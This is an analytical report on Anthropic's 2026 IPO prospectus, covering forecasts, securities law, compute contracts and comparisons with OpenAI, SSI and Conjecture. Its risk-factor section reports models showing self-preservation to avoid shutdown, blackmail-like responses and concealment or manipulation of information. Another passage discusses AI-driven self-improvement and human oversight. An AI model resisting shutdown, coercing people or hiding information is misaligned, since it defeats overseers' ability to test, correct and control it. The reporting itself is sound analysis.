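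Ordering too little compute also proved expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter. It lost $567 million, after making its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. The short-term contracts made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. In Amodei's toy model, a lab that orders too little compute stays profitable, but Anthropic chose to buy the missing compute at a premium.

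### Who made the forecasts, and who doubts them

Anthropic gains from a high forecast because investors will pay more per share if they believe it. It also has a reason to be cautious, since it will probably need to raise money from the same investors again. Anthropic seems to have kept the forecasts it made in 2025 low so that it could beat them, though it may simply have been surprised by how much revenue it earned.

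Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley are the first two banks named on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Underwriters buy the shares at a discount and resell them, so they earn more when an offering raises more. Goldman's projection for 2030 may be careful work, but the firm has a direct interest in selling the stock, and news outlets report different figures for the projection.

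The forecast for 2028 looks less extravagant given the results for 2026. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matched its third, its revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion, and it would have to roughly double in each of the next two years to reach the forecast $190 billion to $200 billion. That would be slower than it has ever grown, but no company can keep growing tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to $5 trillion, about 4% of the world's annual output.

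Mowshowitz quoted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are overrated, as saying there wasn't "a chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its long-range projections. Mowshowitz called the projections modest in many ways and said he would bet on them if offered odds that matched Marcus's confidence. He also quoted a man named Charles who had bet that the run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026. Charles had considered his money lost, but by late October he gave himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning.

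Marcus's reputation depends on AI disappointing people and Amodei's on it meeting expectations, so neither man's confidence is much use as evidence. Sceptics of Anthropic's revenue have a poor record so far. But the people who doubted $100 million in 2023 questioned whether a new company could find customers at all, while doubts about $200 billion concern competition, prices and the supply of chips. Anthropic could still disappoint its shareholders even if it has proved the earlier sceptics completely wrong.

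### Why explicit forecasts stay out of a prospectus

American law gives forecasts less protection when a company is going public than when it is already listed. Under the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, if a listed company identifies a revenue projection as forward-looking and attaches specific warnings about what could go wrong, shareholders who sue when the projection fails will usually lose at an early stage. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour. The usual reason given is that investors have no history of public reporting against which to judge a new company's forecasts.

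Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also gives buyers in a public offering a stronger claim than most shareholders have. They can recover losses if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use that defence.

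A forecast is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Courts may also excuse a projection that came with clear warnings, and an older SEC rule gives some protection to forecasts made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. But Anthropic would have to argue these points in court, perhaps after years of handing over internal emails. Damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price, so a 30% drop on $93.5 billion of stock would expose the company to claims of up to about $28 billion. A revenue target in the prospectus would have to be very persuasive to justify that risk.

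The law also limits what a company can say while it prepares an offering. In February 2026 Amodei could talk on a podcast about revenue of $100 billion or $1 trillion. On 1 June Anthropic announced its confidential draft in a notice that contained no projections. The company said it was publishing the notice under Rule 135, which allows a brief announcement of a planned offering with a few basic facts.

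Investors still want a forecast, because they cannot value a fast-growing company without one. Analysts at the underwriting banks typically supply it. They meet the company's managers, make their own projections of revenue and costs, and discuss the results with large investors. The forecast is then the bank's opinion and not a statement by the company.

Anthropic's prospectus has none of the confident dates and dollar amounts of the 2023 deck, which makes it more reliable but less informative. A reader could mistake the omission for greater modesty about the future. Fund managers who have spoken to the analysts know the growth assumed in the share price, but a small investor may know only what journalists have reported, and they have reported several different figures for Goldman's projection.

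Anthropic defines its run rate as usage fees from the previous 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The figure for the end of October was still blank in the amendment of 2 November. National Law Review warned that comparing it with revenue to the end of September might mislead investors, because the two would cover different periods and use different methods.

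### Forty trillion dollars of work

Anthropic could describe the size of its opportunity without forecasting its own sales. According to *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the company estimated that knowledge workers worldwide did work worth $40 trillion in 2025. Companies often give a "total addressable market", the revenue they would earn if they won every possible customer. Anthropic did not use that term, but the Journal's reporters thought it had effectively suggested one.

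The estimate covers a year that has already ended, so nobody can sue Anthropic over it as a failed projection. Investors have to forecast for themselves how much of that work AI will do and what share of its value Anthropic can charge for.

Both shares could be small. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion, so the $40 trillion is about a third of everything the world produced. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was less than 0.1% of it. An employer who pays $100,000 for a job will not pay that much for software that does it, and competition would push the price down further. If AI eventually did a quarter of this work at a tenth of its present cost, and Anthropic had a fifth of the market, its revenue would be $200 billion a year, about what the press-reported forecast gives for 2028.

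Anthropic also cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative effect on the world economy would reach $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said this was probably too low. IDC's figure is hard to compare with the $40 trillion, which covers a single year, because it is a total over several years. IDC counted economic effects, most of which would go to AI's users.

The prospectus makes much the same pitch as the 2023 deck's line about automating the economy, but adds a dollar value. Unlike in 2023, Anthropic now has customers whose behaviour investors can examine.

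The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Third-quarter revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If Anthropic measured both in the same way, about three quarters of its revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier.

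The retention figure is some of the best evidence for Amodei's theory that better models are worth much more to the same buyer. It doesn't prove the theory, because companies that tried Claude with one team in 2025 might have extended it to the whole staff in 2026 even if the model had not improved.

Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than its compute costs. CNN Chile reported that compute and infrastructure spending rose 382% in the year to the third quarter, while revenue rose 1,127%. In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute for every dollar it earned, and in the first nine months of 2026 it spent 57 cents. In Amodei's public examples, spending ten times as much on a model brings in about ten times the revenue. Anthropic did better than that, but most of its customers in 2026 were using AI agents, which consume far more output than a chatbot. Nobody outside the company can say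 how much of the gain came from larger training runs.

### "Closing the loop"

The prospectus goes further than the deck did on AI that helps to build AI. Anthropic calls the final stage "closing the loop". In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company described this as a future in which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude would continuously improve later versions of Claude. It said that this had not happened and was not inevitable, and reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

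Mowshowitz read the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement Anthropic's "core business plan", and wrote that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. If he is right, investors were buying shares in an attempt at what many safety researchers consider the most dangerous process in the field.

Anthropic said in the November amendment that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create its next frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch article. It was also considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules on the safeguards its models need, to keep humans in control of model development.

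Mowshowitz is probably right about the direction of the plan, since Anthropic treats using AI in its own research as an opportunity as well as a danger. But engineers working faster with AI is very different from a model designing its successor alone. Anthropic was already doing the first, and told investors that it did not yet see a safe way to do the second. "Closing the loop" can mean the whole progression from the first to the second or only the final step, and buying the shares is a much stranger decision if it means only the final step.

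The amendment warned more specifically that, based on Anthropic's internal estimates and expectations for future models, the company might imminently reach the policy's threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Enter.co's *Anthropic: su IA ya está cerca de mejorarse a sí misma* (2026) explained that the threshold is a doubling of the baseline pace of improvement, with the increase plausibly attributable to AI. Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed it, but was still evaluating the data.

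Outside evidence became available three weeks later, just after the listing. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that on certain tasks Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). METR estimated that the growing use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

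Those numbers are very close to the threshold. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. Whether that counts as a doubling attributable to AI depends on how strictly one reads the policy. METR also measured only certain tasks, and Anthropic may use a different baseline.

AI-assisted research attracts investors mainly because it might turn a small lead into a large one. But faster research alone leaves a follower the same number of months behind, as the earlier example of two labs showed. The prospectus gives investors more reason to expect faster progress than to expect that only Anthropic will make it.

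### The same capabilities as risks

Anthropic also listed AI-assisted research among its risks. It warned that models might improve faster than it could develop, test and put in place the measures needed to keep them safe and secure. It added that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened, and might fail again.

This admission should worry an investor more than the general warnings about AI. Anthropic's safety policy relies on the company noticing when it has reached a threshold and then adding safeguards. If it notices six months late, the safeguards will be at least six months late. Faster progress makes that delay more serious, because at twice the baseline pace, six months brings a year's worth of baseline progress.

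Other risk factors concern the models' behavior. Anthropic said its models can show "self-preserving" qualities to avoid being shut down, and can produce responses resembling "blackmail" to persuade people to keep them running. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), which relayed Reuters, added that the models may conceal or manipulate information under certain conditions. Concealment makes a model harder to test, and investors depend on those tests as much as users do.

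Anthropic also told investors that its terms of service limit its liability for what its models do, but not in every case, and that the damage from a catastrophe might be too great for any insurer to cover. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Much of the losses from a catastrophe would therefore fall on people who had never invested in the company or profited from its growth.

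Commentators disagreed about how frank the prospectus was about risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) called it one of the wildest of the decade and quoted its reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated controlling its models as a fairly ordinary problem, and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

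Both descriptions can be true of a filing of more than 400 pages. The filing includes the warning, so Anthropic can't fairly be accused of hiding it. But the risk section also covers copyright disputes and possible taxes on AI, and a reader who gives every page equal attention will see human extinction as one business risk among many. Mowshowitz mostly criticizes the emphasis, and he has a good case on that point.

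The length of the risk section is weak evidence for or against Anthropic's sincerity. Disclosing a danger in advance helps protect a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers would have included every risk they could think of, whether or not the founders worried about them. The specific admissions are more informative, because no standard template would include a company's failure to notice its own acceleration.

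Anthropic was more conventional about its finances, warning that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" and that it might need more money "sooner than expected". It had reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months to September, but about $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Those notes can turn into shares, so they become a larger liability on paper when the company's valuation rises.

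The net loss alone was misleading. extraETF wrote that Anthropic was burning money on a historic scale, while Mowshowitz called the company profitable and pointed out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Mowshowitz was much closer to the truth about cash, which rose slightly in the third quarter, to $131.9 billion. But his claim of profitability, which relied partly on the second quarter's operating profit, was soon out of date, because the amendment showed an operating loss for the third quarter and for the year to date. Anthropic's adjusted measure, which leaves out items such as pay in shares, showed a profit of $4.08 billion for the nine months.

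### What Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute

Anthropic has kept most of its cash but has promised to spend several times that amount. Estimates of its spending commitments have ranged from $320 billion to almost $900 billion because journalists added up different contracts on different dates.

| Amount | What it covers | Date of the document | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years | Draft prospectus, before the public filing | Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz |
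| More than $475 billion | Compute capacity agreements over seven to ten years | 26 October | Mint |
| At least $518 billion | Computing infrastructure over ten years | 26 October | 24 Chasa |
| About $637 billion | Named contracts with seven suppliers | 26 October | Kahawatungu |
| More than $750 billion | Compute agreements plus leases of chips | 26 October | Mint |
| About $800 billion | Compute commitments, rounded | 26 October | Mowshowitz |
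| $320.0 billion | Formal table of contractual obligations | 2 November | National Law Review |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase and lease contracts signed by 30 September or later | 2 November | CNN Chile, National Law Review |
| $150 billion to $175 billion more | Arrangements with no fixed dollar amount | 2 November | National Law Review |

The October figures differ mainly in whether they include chip leases. Anthropic had left its table of obligations blank in the confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing, so reporters had to add up contracts described elsewhere in the text. It filled in the table on 2 November, eight days before it could begin pitching the shares.

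The best single total is $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. It is larger than the $320 billion in the table partly because it includes contracts signed after 30 September, but those contracts are unlikely to explain the whole $575 billion gap. Tables of this kind normally leave out leases that have not started, and Anthropic has leased a great deal of equipment and space that is not yet built. Adding the arrangements without a fixed price brings the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion.

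Before the filing, outsiders had to look for these contracts in other companies' documents. In July 2026 Cape Fear Advisors found one worth $1.25 billion a month in SpaceX's prospectus. It found another in the accounts of the data-centre company TeraWulf, which had signed a twenty-year lease with Anthropic for a site in Kentucky. By October the SpaceX arrangement had grown to about $3.1 billion a month, starting in December 2026, for a total of up to $120.5 billion.

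Anthropic may not have to pay all of that money. Either side can cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic may be committed to only about three months of payments, or $9.3 billion. But according to 24 Chasa, about 80% of the $518 billion was under contracts that Anthropic could not cancel or that required payment even if it did not use the capacity. The SpaceX deal is large enough to account for the remaining 20% or so.

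Anthropic is particularly dependent on Amazon and Google, which are both investors and suppliers. It is due to pay Amazon $110 billion for computing and Google about as much, and sales of Claude through their cloud platforms made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If Anthropic's models fell behind, it would still owe Google the money, while Google could sell its own competing models to the customers Anthropic had lost.

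Anthropic can manage the first payments. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace, and it had nearly twice that amount in cash and short-term investments before the listing. Another $378 billion is due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of about $116 billion a year. The rest is due by 2045.

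These contracts amount to a revenue forecast, even though the prospectus contains no revenue target. If Anthropic keeps spending 57% of its revenue on compute, payments of $116 billion a year imply annual revenue of about $205 billion. That is close to the $190 billion to $200 billion that press reports give for 2028. The match is only approximate, because the payments may not be evenly spread and Anthropic will surely sign more contracts. But revenue of $100 billion a year would not cover these payments.

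The commitments are still well below $300 billion a year, the safer of Amodei's two example orders. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will need more compute than it has ordered, and the $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter suggests it already needed more by then. Anthropic seems to have planned for revenue to keep roughly doubling for a few years, and to have accepted that it would run short of chips if revenue grew faster.

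## How OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Conjecture made their case

OpenAI raised money by pointing to the cost of compute in 2019, before Anthropic did and while several of Anthropic's future founders still worked there. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, has raised billions without a product, and its leader doubts that scaling alone will work. Conjecture, a much smaller lab, took venture capital while criticizing the AI race.

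### OpenAI's need for billions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most human work. By 2018 OpenAI was struggling to keep up with corporate labs. Many of these labs belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time (Fortune, 2019). Elon Musk, OpenAI's biggest early donor, had also reduced his commitment.

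In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that could take outside investment. OpenAI (2019) said it had learned firsthand that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computing power, and had decided to scale much faster than it had planned. It expected to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers.

This was a very loose scaling forecast that gave no revenue figure, target model or date. It came ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, so investors had little evidence for it beyond OpenAI's own experience.

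The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable organization, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*. OpenAI capped their returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the non-profit. By setting the cap so high, OpenAI also signalled that it thought such returns were possible.

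Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a conference that it would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised*, compared this with United Way, a charity that said it raised $4.6 billion a year. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round, about 26 times United Way's annual figure. Altman was right about the amount, though by then OpenAI was selling shares rather than seeking donations.

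### The promise to step aside

OpenAI raised its first outside capital while publicly promising to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI made this promise in its 2018 Charter because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a competition that left no time for safety. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

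In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge because it did not think policy and safety advocacy would be enough. It planned to stay near the front until someone it judged trustworthy got further ahead.

An investor's view of this promise to stop competing should depend on how many companies can profit from AGI. If only one can, OpenAI's shareholders lose nearly everything when a rival wins, even if OpenAI keeps competing, so the promise costs them little. But if several can, stopping would cost them enormous profits. Microsoft and the others invested anyway, perhaps because they thought OpenAI would never have to keep the promise.

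In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, OpenAI still cited both the Charter clause and the profit cap as ways of aligning its incentives with a good outcome. It argued that the cap gave it less reason to pursue unlimited value and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

OpenAI later dropped both safeguards. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the promise to step aside, according to Euronews (2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that the new text put more weight on economic benefits than the Charter had.

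Whether the trigger had been met by then is debatable. In January 2025, Amodei forecast smarter-than-human AI by 2027. If OpenAI believed him and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, the two-year condition was arguably met more than a year before OpenAI dropped the promise. But the promise applied only if another project got close before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's models led Epoch AI's index for almost all of the year to June 2026.

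In a blog post that April, Altman argued instead that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. On this view, helping one project build AGI first is dangerous even if its founders mean well. That is a reasonable objection to the 2018 clause, but also a convenient one for OpenAI, which has hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money at stake.

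Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. This proposal depends on rivals' agreement, unlike the earlier Charter clause, which bound OpenAI whatever they did.

OpenAI has also suggested a way to measure the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model has learned to predict the next word but has had no further training, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of its loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict. Like loss, perplexity falls only slightly with each tenfold increase in compute, and it would not measure gains from later reinforcement learning.

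### "Three Observations"

Altman's clearest general argument for spending more is in *Three Observations*, his February 2025 essay on the economics of AI. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he meant mainly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model.

Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in resources R adds the same amount of intelligence I:

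I = log₁₀ R

This agrees with the 2020 scaling law if intelligence means minus the logarithm of the loss, because each tenfold increase in compute then adds 0.05 to it.

Altman thought each step was worth its rising cost because the value of intelligence rises even faster. In a passage that the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, he called the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential" and therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

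The claim is stronger than Amodei's. Suppose each tenfold increase in spending adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit multiplies value by m. If m stays at 10, value grows in proportion to spending, as in Amodei's story about the pharmaceutical company. If m stays at 5, the value per dollar halves with each step. "Super-exponential" means that m keeps rising. The table uses invented numbers in which m starts at 5 and doubles at each step.

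| Spending | Intelligence added | Value | Value per dollar, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 4 |

Scaling would look like a bad business to an investor who stopped after the second increase, but a very good one to an investor who stayed for the fourth. Altman gave no value for m, so his claim is compatible with either outcome. He also did not explain how to predict the number of bad steps that must come before the good ones.

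Altman also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, which makes the investor's position harder. A lab that cuts its prices at the same rate must sell ten times as much of the same capability each year to earn the same revenue. Most of the "socioeconomic value" could then go to customers, who would get last year's best model for a tenth of the price. Altman was writing about the benefits to society, and his argument doesn't show that OpenAI's shareholders will receive them.

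### OpenAI's numbers to 2030

OpenAI has given much more specific projections in private, and the press has obtained some of them.

| Date | Audience | Projection or claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Investors, with public reporting | About $600 billion of compute by 2030 | Stan |
| May 2026 | Not stated | About $305 billion of cash burned from 2026 to 2030 | Stan |
| July 2026 | Parties to a computing deal | $856 billion of compute and infrastructure, $278 billion of cash burned, $350 billion of revenue in 2030 | Stan, CNA, NDTV Profit |
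| September 2026 | Investors | About $70 billion of annualized revenue | Landymore |
| October 2026 | Not stated | About $50 billion of annualized revenue | Landymore |

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, pointed out that OpenAI's compute figure rose by about 43% in five months while its expected cash burn fell. She attributed this to partners financing much of the construction, which keeps some of the cost out of OpenAI's cash flow. She also warned that the February figure may have covered only compute, while the July one included infrastructure.

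The audience may also explain some of the gap. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030* carried a Bloomberg report that the July presentation related to a computing deal, so its figures should not be treated as simply a pitch for shares. A seller of computing power wants a customer who plans to buy a lot of it, while a shareholder worried about overspending would prefer a smaller number.

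According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, OpenAI expected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and a total of $840 billion over the five years through 2030. Compute and infrastructure would cost about $1.02 for every dollar of revenue, excluding salaries. Anthropic spent 57 cents per dollar of revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026. To reach $350 billion, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by an average of 77% a year, much slower than its growth at the time.

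OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 looked achievable. Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that revenue rose roughly 50% from the second quarter to the third, to $10 billion. The two quarters brought in about $16.7 billion, so OpenAI needed about $19 billion from the other two to meet its forecast. Another quarter of 50% growth would bring in $15 billion of that. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, far more than Anthropic lost that quarter.

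OpenAI's statements about its current sales were less reliable. Landymore (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company reported $50 billion of annualized revenue in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $40 billion. A company growing as fast as OpenAI will end a quarter well above its average for that quarter, so $50 billion is believable, but $70 billion is very hard to reconcile with the accounts. By contrast, Anthropic's private run rates closely matched its later filing.

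OpenAI then had trouble raising the $30 billion or more it had sought at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion amid growing doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, later reported that the round raised $15 billion.

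That was still a valuation 47% higher than in March, so investors had hardly abandoned the company. They may have preferred Anthropic's smaller losses, or disliked waiting longer to sell their shares. OpenAI had postponed its listing to 2027, citing its work on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. Technology shares were falling that week and OpenAI was losing over $10 billion a quarter, so it also had financial reasons to wait.

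### Safe Superintelligence: billions without a product

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. The company promised that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It also intended to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

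Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion within four months of its founding, at a valuation of $5 billion. In 2025 it raised about $2 billion more at a valuation of $30 billion, or $32 billion according to other reports. SSI had about 20 employees at the time, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The lower valuation therefore came to about $1.5 billion per employee. SSI had told investors it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

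It isn't publicly known whether SSI showed investors a scaling curve, but Sutskever has been openly sceptical of the usual one. He told Reuters in 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. In November 2025 he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies like scaling because it is a low-risk way to spend money, while research is much harder to invest in. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported his view that the field is moving from an era of scale to an era of research, in which progress depends on new ideas.

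Ilya Sutskever pitched Safe Superintelligence on his reputation and an undisclosed research idea. He told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", and people listened because of his part in the research behind ChatGPT. James Cham, an investor whose firm had not bought shares, called the investment "super-high risk" but possibly a chance to help change the world.

An investor could justify a bet like that without a smooth scaling curve. If an investor thought a company with safe superintelligence would be worth $5 trillion, a $32 billion valuation was fair as long as SSI had about a 0.64% chance of becoming that company, ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting. Scaling forecasts make returns look predictable, but SSI's investors seem to have accepted that theirs were not.

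SSI relied mainly on secrecy to protect itself from rivals, and even made job candidates leave their phones in a signal-blocking case. It still lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta's new superintelligence lab in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In July 2026 SSI turned to scaling after all. NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in the company and access to its newest Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude". Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected to reach that level within 12 months. Sutskever said the lab now had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

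That is consistent with his earlier doubts, since he had questioned whether more compute would fix the standard method but never claimed that a better method would not need compute. SSI has not publicly forecast what results it expects from the tenfold increase in compute.

Nvidia did not disclose how much it invested in SSI. Singh, citing The Economist, reported that it invested $5 billion, bringing SSI's total funding to $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion. Nvidia invested after getting rare access to SSI's research, which suggests that it saw something promising. But its investment is weaker evidence of that than an independent investor's would be, because SSI will presumably spend some of the money on Nvidia's chips.

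SSI was also becoming less insulated from commercial pressure. Globes reported in August that investors were pressing the company for a product and that its first model might be near, but there had been no launch by the end of November. A lab without customers does not face their deadlines, but its investors still want their money back eventually, and they may grow impatient sooner if it has no revenue.

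SSI's history is good evidence that a famous safety-focused researcher can raise a few billion dollars without a public scaling forecast. Other founders have done something similar. The Economist counted 29 new research labs that had raised a combined $23 billion in two years, and fewer than 35% of them had a commercial product. But SSI's $8 billion is about a fifteenth of what OpenAI raised in March 2026 alone. To raise as much as OpenAI, reputation is probably not enough, and a lab has to explain what it will do with the compute and who will eventually pay for it.

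### Conjecture and bounded AI

Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company, opened in London in 2022. Its co-founder and chief executive, Connor Leahy, became one of the best-known critics of the race to build AGI. Yet its early backers overlapped with those of the labs in that race, and included Sam Bankman-Fried, who led Anthropic's Series B, and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded SSI.

Conjecture has investigated Cognitive Emulation, which Singh describes as an architecture meant to limit what AI systems can do and make them reason in ways people can understand and control. This is nearly the reverse of a scaling pitch, in which the product becomes more valuable because its abilities keep growing. Investors could still make money if businesses will pay more for AI whose work they can check, but they would be betting on reliability rather than on having the most capable model.

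Conjecture's investor materials are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it projected revenue or larger models to investors, and a lab that criticizes racing can still tell investors that it will win. Conjecture also raised far less than the other three, so it is weak evidence of whether a lab could fund frontier models with this kind of pitch.

### The four labs side by side

The available documents make Anthropic look unusually aggressive because its claim about rivals comes from a leaked investor deck, while OpenAI's promise to step aside comes from a public charter. OpenAI's 2019 investor presentations, which have not leaked, might contain bolder claims than the Charter does. The table covers only what is known, so an empty cell is not evidence that a lab said nothing.

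| Lab | Forecast | Use of funds | Claim about rivals | Safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model ten times more capable than the best of 2023; by 2026, $40 trillion of knowledge work as the potential market, with no revenue target in the prospectus | Chips and model development, then very large compute contracts | Developers of the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | Responsible Scaling Policy; a trust that elects four of seven directors |
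| OpenAI | "Billions of dollars" of investment in 2019; $856 billion of compute and infrastructure by 2030 and $350 billion of revenue that year in the July 2026 presentation | Cloud computing, staff and supercomputers | Would stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI and assist it; dropped in April 2026 | Charter clause and profit cap, both abandoned; a 2026 proposal for agreed limits on superintelligence |
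| Safe Superintelligence | No public forecast of capability or revenue; ten times the compute within 12 months of July 2026 | Secret research, then Nvidia systems to scale it up | A "different mountain to climb" | Safety ahead of capabilities; no product before superintelligence |
| Conjecture | None known | Alignment research, including Cognitive Emulation | Critical of racing; no known claim to a lasting lead | AI with bounded abilities that people can understand and control |

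## What Anthropic said about racing and what it did

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic publicly warned that competition between AI developers could end in catastrophe, and asked investors for money to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. The warning appeared in *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published on 8 March, about a month before TechCrunch reported on the company's pitch deck. The company wrote that rapid progress "may trigger competitive races" in which corporations or nations deploy untrustworthy AI systems.

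### A reluctance to go first

Anthropic said in "Core views" that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, even when it kept the methods secret.

Anthropic gave Claude as its example. The company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

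Amodei later said he had held Claude back to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, according to TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after his decision, and the race began anyway. TIME wrote that the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

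Anthropic was unwilling to be the first to show the public a much better chatbot, but would compete once OpenAI had done so. Although this rule was rather limited, following it is the best early evidence that Anthropic would give up money to avoid speeding up the field. But the company had only about 50 employees then, and no product revenue for investors to worry about.

### Why a safety lab would need the best models

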